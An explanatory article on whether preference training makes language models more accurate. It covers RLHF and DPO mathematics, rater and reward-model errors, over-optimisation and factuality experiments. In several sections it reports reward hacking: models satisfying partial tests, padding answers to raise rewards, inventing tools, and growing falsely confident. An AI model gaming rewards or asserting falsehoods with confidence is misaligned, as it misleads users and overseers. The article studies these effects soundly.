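# Does preference optimisation without correctness feedback make language models more accurate?

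## Preference, correctness and accuracy: what the terms mean

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and writes by picking one token after another. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then adjust it until it answers questions in a way people find useful. Much of this adjustment is preference optimisation, which makes the model more likely to give the answers that a person, or a model of a person, ranks higher. Training with correctness feedback instead uses a check of whether answers are correct, such as a reference answer, a program test, a proof checker or a fact check.

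Preference optimisation might raise accuracy because, other things being equal, people prefer correct answers to incorrect ones. But answers also differ in length, tone and assurance, and a rater who does not know the correct answer has little else to judge by. Whether accuracy improves also depends on what "more accurate" means, since people use the phrase for at least four different things.

### From raw text to answers

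Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to give more probability to the token that actually comes next in a text. The result, a base model, continues text rather than responding to a user. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It starts with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, also correctly names Bush and gives the dates of his two terms.

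Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argued that a well-fitted base model will produce some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. They showed that a model's error rate when writing answers is at least about twice its error rate on the easier task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could use to sort them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they predict that the base model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This bound applies only to base models. Later training can lower the error rate, if only by getting the model to say "I don't know".

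Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model on those answers with the same next-token objective. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts and a team of about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

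The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs, in order of preference, for each of 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to fit a reward model, which predicts how highly a rater would score an answer. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely, on 31,000 prompts. In this last step the reward model supplied the scores, and no person scored the answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

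Many current pipelines add a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of models, describes a pipeline with preference tuning between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Human raters have become fairly rare in the preference stage. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's preference data consisted of 125,000 pairs from a heuristic, another 125,000 judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

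The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that developers often skip preference tuning entirely when a program can grade the result, as in much work on reasoning and software agents. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, reserves its reward model for open-ended quality, where no such program exists. So developers tend to rely most on preference signals where they have no easy way to measure accuracy.

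### Turning comparisons into training

A rater reports only that answer A is better than answer B. Training needs a number for each answer, and the usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater choosing A over B is

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If responses A and B have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. If A scores one point higher, its chance is about 73%, and if it scores three points higher, about 95%. Developers fit a reward model by choosing parameters that make these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The choices are noisy, and the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

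The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows formally. A reward model therefore has no zero point that means "false". A rater shown two wrong answers still picks one. Lambert likewise notes that the "chosen" answer in the data is often just the better of those available, and that a model can learn from a pair in which both are incorrect.

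With scores in hand, the training objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model, which is the model before preference training. E is the average over prompts and over the answers π gives. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π_ref's (the average of log(π/π_ref) over π's answers), and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is only reliable on answers like those it was fitted to, and without the penalty the language model may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

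This objective has an exact solution:

π_new(y given x) = π_ref(y given x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, take the old probability of each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with its reward, and rescale.

Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 70% of the time, with β at 0.5. If the correct answer scores one point higher, its odds rise by a factor of exp(2), about 7.4, and its probability rises to 76%. If the wrong answer scores one point higher because raters prefer it, the same formula lowers the correct answer's probability to about 5%. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, and a very improbable one needs a very large reward to reach a noticeable probability. A real training run only approximates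 this optimum, but the formula is a good guide to which way the probabilities will move.

RLHF pursues the optimum by way of a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses the solution to skip that step. Rearranged, the solution gives the reward in terms of the two language models:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their scores, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on pairs of answers:

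loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Each training step raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, and does so more strongly when the model's implied scores rank the pair contrary to the rater's choice. The loss has no term for whether either answer is true.

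DPO typically learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas reinforcement learning scores the answers the model is currently producing, which is why *Rufus-Air* uses reinforcement learning. This difference affects how well the training works, but not the kind of signal the model learns from.

### What counts as a check

The objective above works with any r. If r comes from a reward model fitted to human choices, the procedure is RLHF. If r is 1 when an answer matches the most frequent answer among the model's own samples and 0 otherwise, r is a majority-vote reward, which measures the model's agreement with itself. If r is 1 when the answer matches an answer key or the program passes its tests, r is correctness feedback.

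The field's vocabulary blurs this distinction. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses "unsupervised reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a group of methods that includes training a model on its own votes. "Verifiable" describes the tasks, which have answers that somebody could check, though the voting methods don't check them during training. The paper does separate "intrinsic" rewards, such as those based on the model's votes, from "external" ones, such as the result from a compiler or proof assistant. But some of the external rewards are based on comparing the model's output with existing web text, which may be wrong.

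For borderline cases, it helps to imagine two answers that look equally good, one true and one false, and ask whether they would get different scores.

When a rater looks up every claim and the results decide the ranking, the preference is correctness feedback, because it separates correct answers from incorrect ones. But a rater can find an error in an answer and still rank it first because it is more helpful, so the instructions matter a good deal. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to put helpfulness first when collecting training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. A model trained on the first set of judgements and evaluated by the second is not learning from a fact check, however careful the labelers were.

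If a rater has three minutes and no time to search, the score distinguishes the two answers by correctness only where the rater already knows the fact or notices an error. Such a score measures preference but also carries some information about truth. How much it carries, and which errors raters tend to miss, are empirical questions.

A reward model fitted to expert comparisons is the case most likely to mislead, because the experts may have checked every answer they compared. But the model scores a new answer, which no expert has seen, using only the text of the prompt and the answer. It will give a low score to a false statement that resembles the errors the experts marked down, but may well fail to penalise a new error that is fluently written. Training with it is therefore preference optimisation, from a better-informed source than usual. The reward model's imitation of raters is also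 not very exact, at least in the one case with published figures to hand. The InstructGPT reward models, which were fitted to the comparisons of ordinary contractors rather than experts, predicted their own raters' choices 72.4% of the time and those of a held-out group 69.6% of the time.

Suppose a model is asked to write a function that returns the absolute value of a number, and the only tests try 3 and 0. A function that returns its input unchanged passes both tests but fails on every negative number. The test results still count as correctness feedback, because something outside the model and the rater compared the output with the right result. But the feedback is poor, and a model trained on it can learn only to satisfy the tests. Real checks are often partial in this way. For example, a symbolic integration system described by He and colleagues verifies a proposed answer by evaluating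 it numerically at sampled points, which takes little computation and is usually enough.

### Four things people mean by "more accurate"

Below, "accuracy" without a qualifier means the share of questions answered correctly. A change in that share, or a looser claim that a model has become "more accurate", can reflect quite different events.

A model may become more accurate by gaining the ability to produce correct answers that it could not produce before, or by more often giving correct answers that it could already produce. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the second with a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to be aware of the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Moving probability from the misconception to the truth raises accuracy without adding knowledge.

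Two measurements, pass@k and maj@k, help to tell these apart. Both use k answers sampled from the model for each question. Pass@k is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the k, and maj@k is the share whose most frequent answer is correct. If two samples in ten give the right date and six agree on a wrong one, the question counts towards pass@10 but not maj@10. When maj@k rises and pass@k stays flat, the model is most likely giving correct answers more often to questions it could already sometimes answer correctly.

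Pass@k is a lenient measure of knowledge, though, and on some questions it is meaningless. Random guessing scores 99.9% on pass@10 when the questions are yes-or-no, compared with under 3% when they ask for birthdays.

Researchers dispute how much of the improvement after pretraining comes from models getting better at stating what they already know. Lambert describes an "elicitation" view, on which later training mostly extracts what the base model already contains. He reports that the Allen Institute for AI raised the benchmark average of a small open model, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48 by changing the later training while keeping the base model essentially the same. That training combines several methods, so the figure cannot show how much preference optimisation contributed. Lambert thinks the elicitation view is likely to hold only for lighter training recipes, and not for frontier models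 trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* says that reinforcement learning is limited too, because it cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes.

A model can also make fewer false claims by saying less. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that responds "I don't know" to everything and so never errs. Saying less can raise factual precision, the share of stated claims that are true, while accuracy falls. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues reported how often answers were truthful and, separately, how often they were both truthful and informative.

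Finally, a model may become better calibrated, which means that its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A well-calibrated model may still know very little. A model that gives every answer with 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help in deciding which answers to trust. Calibration can also conflict with the other goals. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) observes that developers' later training reduces false statements but makes calibration somewhat worse.

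A made-up quiz shows how far these can differ. The quiz has 100 questions with five options each, and the developer of the model taking it trains the model in a way that discourages "I don't know".

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 64 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 36 |
| "I don't know" | 20 | 0 |
| Share of given answers that are true | 75% | 64% |
| Average stated confidence | 75% | 90% |

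The model now guesses on the 20 questions it used to decline, and one guess in five is correct, so accuracy rises by four points. Its knowledge hasn't changed, but it makes 16 more false claims, and its confidence, which used to match how often its answers were right, is now 26 points too high. Reversing the training would lower accuracy by four points but lead to far fewer false claims. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so the model that guesses scores higher on most leaderboards.

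Something similar happens in real training runs, even with correctness feedback. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At intervals they also gave it requests that only a specific software tool could fulfil, such as the current time in a named town, and withheld the tool. The model should have said that the tool was missing. As its accuracy on the mathematics rose, it invented tools or misused irrelevant ones more often.

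In a companion run on tool-use tasks, the task reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the rate of such responses when no tool was available rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. In a version of that run without a written reasoning step, the rate reached only 41.4% and the reward 0.28.

The size of the effect varies a lot between models. Turning on reasoning mode in Qwen3-8B, a newer model, raised the same rate only from 4.1% to 5.4%, and in every case another language model judged the results. Still, the check covered only mathematical answers and did not reward this model for admitting what it could not do. When Yin and colleagues used DPO to discourage the inventions, the rate fell, but the model's performance on its tasks also fell substantially.

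## What a preference judgement can say about correctness

Whether training on preference judgements makes a model more accurate depends on which errors raters notice and on what else they reward.

### Two arguments

The argument that preference optimisation raises accuracy has three premises:

1. On many questions the model can already produce a correct answer, but does not do so reliably.
2. Raters prefer correct answers to incorrect ones more often than not.
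3. Training moves probability towards the answers that raters prefer.

So the model will give correct answers more often.

Repeated sampling can test whether the model already has the ability to answer correctly. If pass@k on open-ended questions is hardly higher than accuracy, training has little to bring out. Researchers can test the claim that raters favour true answers by showing them pairs in which exactly one answer is known to be true. If raters choose the true answer half the time or less, the claim is false. The claim about training would fail if preferred answers did not become more probable, though the solution formula gives good reason to expect that they will.

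The argument works even if raters are not very reliable. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analysed a family of methods that includes DPO, using a simplified model of the data in which some labels flip at random. If there are enough comparisons and the preferred answers differ clearly from the rejected ones, the trained model ranks new pairs almost perfectly even when close to half the labels are flipped. When the answers differ less clearly, it needs many more comparisons.

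This result applies to random mistakes, which cancel out, but not to shared errors, which push the model the same way on many questions. If 30% of raters click the wrong button, the other 70% outvote them. Hiring more raters will not help, however, if most raters believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. Raters might choose correctly on average because they do well on easy questions, which the model already gets right, while doing worse than chance on questions where the model's answers vary. Training can make a large difference only on those questions, so raters need to favour the correct answers there.

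The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Raters judge largely by appearance, such as length, layout and assurance.
2. Some errors are invisible to them.
3. Training exploits whatever raises the score.

So the answers will look better, and accuracy need not improve.

The essay *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down refusals, admissions of uncertainty and minimal answers, and that models therefore learn to assert things by default.

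If raters made the same choices after someone rewrote the answers in a different style, the claim about appearance would be wrong. If ordinary raters found as many errors as careful experts do, the worry about invisible errors would be unfounded. If long training runs raised the score and an independent measure of truth together, that would be strong evidence against the claim about exploitation.

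Exploitation can be a problem even when the reward comes from a fact check. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a reward called FactGRPO, which depends on how many of an answer's claims a checker can support. True claims that have nothing to do with the question count as much as relevant ones, and adding more of this filler raises the reward. This doesn't establish that the reward caused the padding, because filler appeared in about two fifths of the long answers from every method that wrote at length.

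The two conclusions are compatible, since the second is only that accuracy need not improve. Whether it improves in a particular training run depends on how much raters reward correctness and style, and on what the model was producing before the run.

### A worked example

Suppose raters effectively give an answer 0.5 points for being correct and 1.5 points for a confident style, and the reward model has learned these scores exactly. The table shows the solution formula's results under a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model (β = 1) and a weaker one (β = 0.5).

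| Answer | Score | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 0.5 | 30% | 15.3% | 5.6% |
| Correct, assured | 2.0 | 10% | 22.9% | 37.6% |
| Wrong, plain | 0 | 20% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Wrong, assured | 1.5 | 40% | 55.6% | 55.4% |
| **Accuracy** | | **40%** | **38.2%** | **43.2%** |

At β = 1 accuracy falls, even though the raters reward correctness. In the reference model, 60% of plain answers and 20% of assured ones are correct. Training raises these shares to 71% and 29%, but overall accuracy still falls because assured answers, which are usually wrong, grow from half of the output to 78%.

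At β = 0.5, assured answers make up 93% of the output, so there is little more to gain from style. Lowering β further mainly replaces wrong assured answers with correct assured ones, which score half a point higher. Accuracy reaches 65% at β = 0.25 and approaches 100% as β approaches zero, because the highest-scoring answer happens to be correct.

Whether accuracy rises or falls at first depends on the average scores of correct and wrong answers. Correct answers from this reference model average 0.875 points and wrong ones average 1.0, so a small amount of training lowers accuracy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater comparing a correct and a wrong answer in the same style picks the correct one 62% of the time, but this falls to 47% when the two are drawn at random from this model's correct and wrong answers. Whether raters prefer correct answers therefore depends on which pairs one counts,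 and the relevant pairs for training are those the model produces.

Now suppose the model never gives a correct answer in an assured style. Its answers are correct and plain 40% of the time, wrong and plain 20% of the time, and wrong and assured 40% of the time. Accuracy again starts at 40%, but falls to 24.9% at β = 1 and 11.7% at β = 0.5. The formula cannot raise a probability of zero, so the highest-scoring answer the model can give is a wrong one. Further training therefore brings accuracy closer to zero.

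The raters and their scores are the same in both cases. If the raters ignored style and still gave half a point for correctness, accuracy would rise to 52% at β = 1 in both cases.

### What raters miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much factual errors matter to raters and how many of these errors they catch. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, for ten kinds of error. A different group scored the same texts for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

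They then gave the models hidden instructions about tone, such as to answer cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Instructed tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
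| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. They were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence per pair of answers at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so they spent less than three minutes on a typical pair.

The researchers concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. They checked 300 examples for each type of error across five sets of instructions, or about 60 per set, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. The cautious answers were also shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. But these problems are too small to explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

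This is good evidence that ordinary raters miss some errors, and that they are more likely to miss them when an answer sounds confident. It does not refute the claim that raters favour correct answers, because the raters did not choose between a true answer and a false one, and they gave lower quality scores when they noticed errors.

An answer's appearance may also sometimes indicate whether it is correct. The researchers found factual errors in 18.6% of answers written in complex, technical language and 25.0% of those written in simple language, though these samples are just as small.

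General impressions affected the judgements too. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt, they marked more factual errors in it, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. But quality scores followed errors more closely when the same person had just checked for them, so changing the rating task might make the same raters' scores more informative about truth.

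### Reward models and polished falsehoods

In RLHF the scores come from a reward model, so it matters whether the reward model can recognise a correct answer when a wrong one is more polished. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests this. For each prompt it pairs a correct answer with a subtly wrong one, in most cases both from GPT-4o. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. In the hard comparisons the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

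Leading reward models of the time chose the correct answer in 46.6% of the hard comparisons, below the 50% expected from random guessing. This average includes code, mathematics and safety prompts, and the "correct" answer to some safety prompts is a refusal, so it doesn't measure factual accuracy alone. The benchmark is still in use, for example in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which tries to remove such biases from reward models.

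In one of the examples, a reward model gave 4.48 to the correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same statement with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong statement. The longer wrong answer scored only 0.18 points more than the correct one, but with β at 0.05 the solution formula would multiply its odds over the correct answer by about 37.

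Reward models have since improved. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could pick the one accurate answer from four, so guessing would score 25%. The 21 top models it lists, some of them chat models acting as judges, scored between 67.4% and 87.2%. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had been among the best on the earlier test, scored 69.9%, and its successor of the same size scored 84.6%.

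These scores support the claim that preference signals can carry a lot of information about truth. But the test is easier than the hard comparisons in one respect, since the wrong answers have no deliberate advantage in style. Also, an answer counted as inaccurate only if two language models independently judged it inaccurate, so the most worrying errors, those neither model could detect, were not counted as errors.

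A more polished answer does not always get a higher score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a reward model that, for the question "What is the capital of Italy?", gave its highest score to the single word "Rome". It gave a lower score to "It is Rome" and marked down "Rome, also known as The City of Love". This was a single, very easy question, on which the reward model could detect the wrong nickname.

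The size of the bias also varies by style and reward model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how strongly reward models favour writing that resembles a particular language model's. This preference accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, but 4–16% for individual models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) warns that reward models may favour assertive wording regardless of accuracy. This tendency is hard to separate from favouring agreement with the user.

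### Over-optimisation

Even a small bias can grow during training, as the model shifts towards answers that benefit from it. Past some point, the reward model's score may keep rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in an artificial setting because human comparisons are expensive. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score. They optimised both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

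Under both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b × log d)

For best-of-n, a is the initial rate of improvement and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b). With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Past d = 4, the chosen answers would be worse than the starting model's. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still held up to n = 60,000.

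Larger proxy reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, led to better gold scores and less over-optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting model, although the team cautioned that this might depend on their settings.

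Noise in the proxy explains part of the pattern. Some answers get a high proxy score by luck, so selecting for high scores partly selects for luck. If noise and true quality are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an answer one point above the mean on the proxy will, on average, be half a point above the mean in quality. Noise of this kind makes the gains smaller than they look, but it can't turn them into losses.

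Training can make answers less accurate only if the reward model misjudges answers unlike those in the comparisons. Suppose longer answers were always better in the comparisons, and the reward model learned to reward length. Training could then produce answers far longer than any in the comparisons, at lengths where adding more no longer helps.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) analysed this mechanism in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model that fits the reference model's answers as well as possible is generally not the best fit for the trained model's answers, even with unlimited comparisons. They therefore refitted the reward model at intervals, giving more weight to comparisons between answers that the current model was likely to write. This worked better than standard RLHF and DPO on a summarisation task and a chatbot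 task. The method reuses the existing labels, so it cannot correct errors that the raters missed.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula that describes over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

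More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which increases by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The pattern persisted when random noise changed about a third of the labels. They chose among sampled answers, or reweighted them using the solution formula, and did not train a language model or use human raters.

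This evidence supports the claim that optimisation exploits whatever raises the score, but it is weaker evidence about accuracy because the gold score is itself a preference score. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out errors that arise when labellers choose answers that only appear to be what they want. If the gold model misses the same errors as the raters, its score could rise while accuracy falls, and accuracy may peak at a different point from the gold score.

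### When a better reward model doesn't help

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, found that a more accurate reward model does not always produce a better language model. They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions, using reward models from different stages of fitting. The reward models that judged factuality ranged in accuracy from 64% to 77%. The best language models came from reward models of moderate accuracy, whether those judged factuality, relevance or completeness.

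A reward model's accuracy depends only on whether it puts two answers in the right order, but training also depends on how far apart it scores them. A reward model that always scores the correct answer 0.01 points higher is 100% accurate, but at β = 1 it raises the odds of a correct answer by only 1%. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is also weak evidence of accuracy on the unfamiliar answers that come up later in training.

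Chen and colleagues suggest that training with the most accurate reward models led to overfitting, but their data don't point to a single mechanism. On relevance, the reward model that worked best gave higher and more variable scores than the most accurate one, while on factuality its scores were higher but less variable.

The finding also comes from one dataset, one reward-model architecture and only T5-family language models. More importantly, the experiment used other reward models to score the results. The one used for factuality was 77.8% accurate, only slightly more accurate than the best reward model used in training. So the experiment doesn't establish that a less accurate reward model leads to more truthful answers.

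Malik and colleagues also found that the top-scoring reward model is not always the best one to train with. Scores on their benchmark predicted results in best-of-n sampling well, but performance in reinforcement learning could drop significantly if the reward model and the language model came from different base models. A developer who wants more accurate answers therefore can't rely on a leaderboard to choose a reward model, and has to train with it and check the resulting answers.

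## What preference training has done to factual accuracy

Since 2022, researchers have compared the factual accuracy of models before and after preference training, and have found both gains and losses. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the raters or judges knew, and in whether the researchers counted wrong claims, correct claims or correct answers.

### Early results

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with its base model, GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. On tasks that called for using only the text in the prompt, such as summarising, it invented content in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But reinforcement learning lowered scores on several standard benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The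 team reduced these losses, which they called an "alignment tax", by mixing pretraining text into the last stage of training.

GPT-3 had been through neither supervised fine-tuning nor preference training, so comparing it with InstructGPT measures the combined effect of both. In the paper's charts, the model given only supervised fine-tuning invented content less often than the models that also went through reinforcement learning. When the prompt asked for "I have no comment" in cases of doubt, InstructGPT gave that reply instead of a falsehood more often than GPT-3 did.

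OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) better isolates the effect of the later training. On multiple-choice exam questions, the model averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after, although its confidence became a poorer guide to correctness. Scores on TruthfulQA improved much more, but OpenAI had trained its reward models partly on comparisons involving answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as false, so this improvement doesn't show what training on general preferences would have done.

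*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) kept the starting model fixed and varied the preference data. Good data improved instruction following and truthfulness (measured by TruthfulQA) by up to 8%. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed. The most effective dataset had separate ratings for several qualities, including truthfulness.

An exam question tests only whether the model picks the right option. Long answers also vary in how many claims the model makes and how far those claims go beyond the facts it has learned. Later studies therefore examined long answers, and most measured factual precision rather than accuracy.

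### Changing only the labels

If preference labels cause errors, changing which answer in each pair is labelled better should change the error rate, even if the answers and training method stay the same.

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, tested this with DPO. They started from a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, some judged by people and some by models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, marked each answer as factual or not. A language model also rewrote correct answers to include two or three plausible errors. The team then selected 45,000 pairs from the combined data, with a chosen mix of true and false answers.

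Their method, F-DPO, makes two changes to DPO. When the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is true, it swaps them. It also adds a term to the loss for pairs that contain one true and one false answer. Let m be the difference between the two log ratios in the DPO loss given earlier, which measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The F-DPO loss is

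loss = −log σ( β(m − λΔh) )

After the swaps, Δh is 1 if the chosen answer is true and the rejected one false, and 0 if both are true or both are false. When Δh is 0, the formula is the ordinary DPO loss. The main experiments used a λ of 100.

The extra term changes how long the model keeps learning from a pair. A pair's influence on each training step is proportional to the weight σ(−β(m − λΔh)), which shrinks as m grows. With β = 0.1, for example, an ordinary pair starts with a weight of 0.5, which falls below 0.01 by the time m reaches 50. A pair with one true and one false answer starts with a weight of almost 1 and still has a weight above 0.99 at m = 50, so these pairs dominate the later part of training.

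GPT-4o-mini scored answers to held-out prompts from 0 to 10, and any answer that scored below 5 counted as a hallucination. The table shows the hallucination rates for the five models on which the team also tested the swap alone, using the ordinary DPO loss.

| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO with swaps | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
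| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |

The columns for DPO with and without swaps give the cleanest comparison. The swaps lowered the rate in all five models, and the extra term lowered it further in all but Gemma-2-9B.

The evidence that ordinary DPO does harm is weaker. Across seven models, including two smaller ones, the rate rose in five and fell in two, and the average went from 22.0% to 22.1%. Every rate is a multiple of 0.2%, which is consistent with 500 test answers. If there were 500, the rise for Gemma-2-9B is ten answers and could easily be chance. The rise for Qwen2-7B is 28 answers, which is less likely to be chance. F-DPO also raised the rate for Gemma-2-2B, from 9.8% to 11.6%.

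The team also tried the extra term without the swaps, and this worked better than ordinary DPO in all five models. This may be because of how the formula handles bad labels. If the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is true, Δh is −1, so the loss behaves as if the model had already learned the pair, and the pair has almost no influence. Ignoring bad labels in this way gives part of the benefit of correcting them.

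The experiment shows what happens when a good number of the pairs in the data favour falsehoods. The team chose the mix of pairs, so the results can't show how often raters prefer falsehoods in practice.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, varied the preference labels used to train a larger model, Meta's Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers, then applied DPO to pairs of the model's own answers. For one set of pairs, the fine-tuned model judged which answer followed the instruction better. No person compared answers at this stage, so the experiment tests preferences for helpfulness rather than human preferences. A second set was limited to instructions that call for facts. For these pairs, a fact checker split each answer into single claims and looked them up, and the answer with the larger share of correct claims was preferred.

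The automatic tool FActScore measured factual precision by splitting text into claims and checking each one against reference text. The three test sets were 183 biographies, 241 factual requests from the general benchmark AlpacaEval, and 141 knowledge-intensive prompts from the FAVA collection.

| Preference training | Biographies | AlpacaEval facts | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 38.6% | 54.4% |
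| Helpfulness pairs | 42.3% | 41.6% | 52.9% |
| Fact-checked pairs | 47.1% | 48.2% | 57.9% |
| Both | 44.9% | 45.0% | 56.4% |

Training on helpfulness pairs slightly lowered factual precision on two test sets and raised it on a third. Training on fact-checked pairs raised it on all three, but GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the helpfulness-trained model's answers about 59% of the time. A model trained on both sets of pairs was about as helpful as one trained on helpfulness pairs alone, and had higher factual precision.

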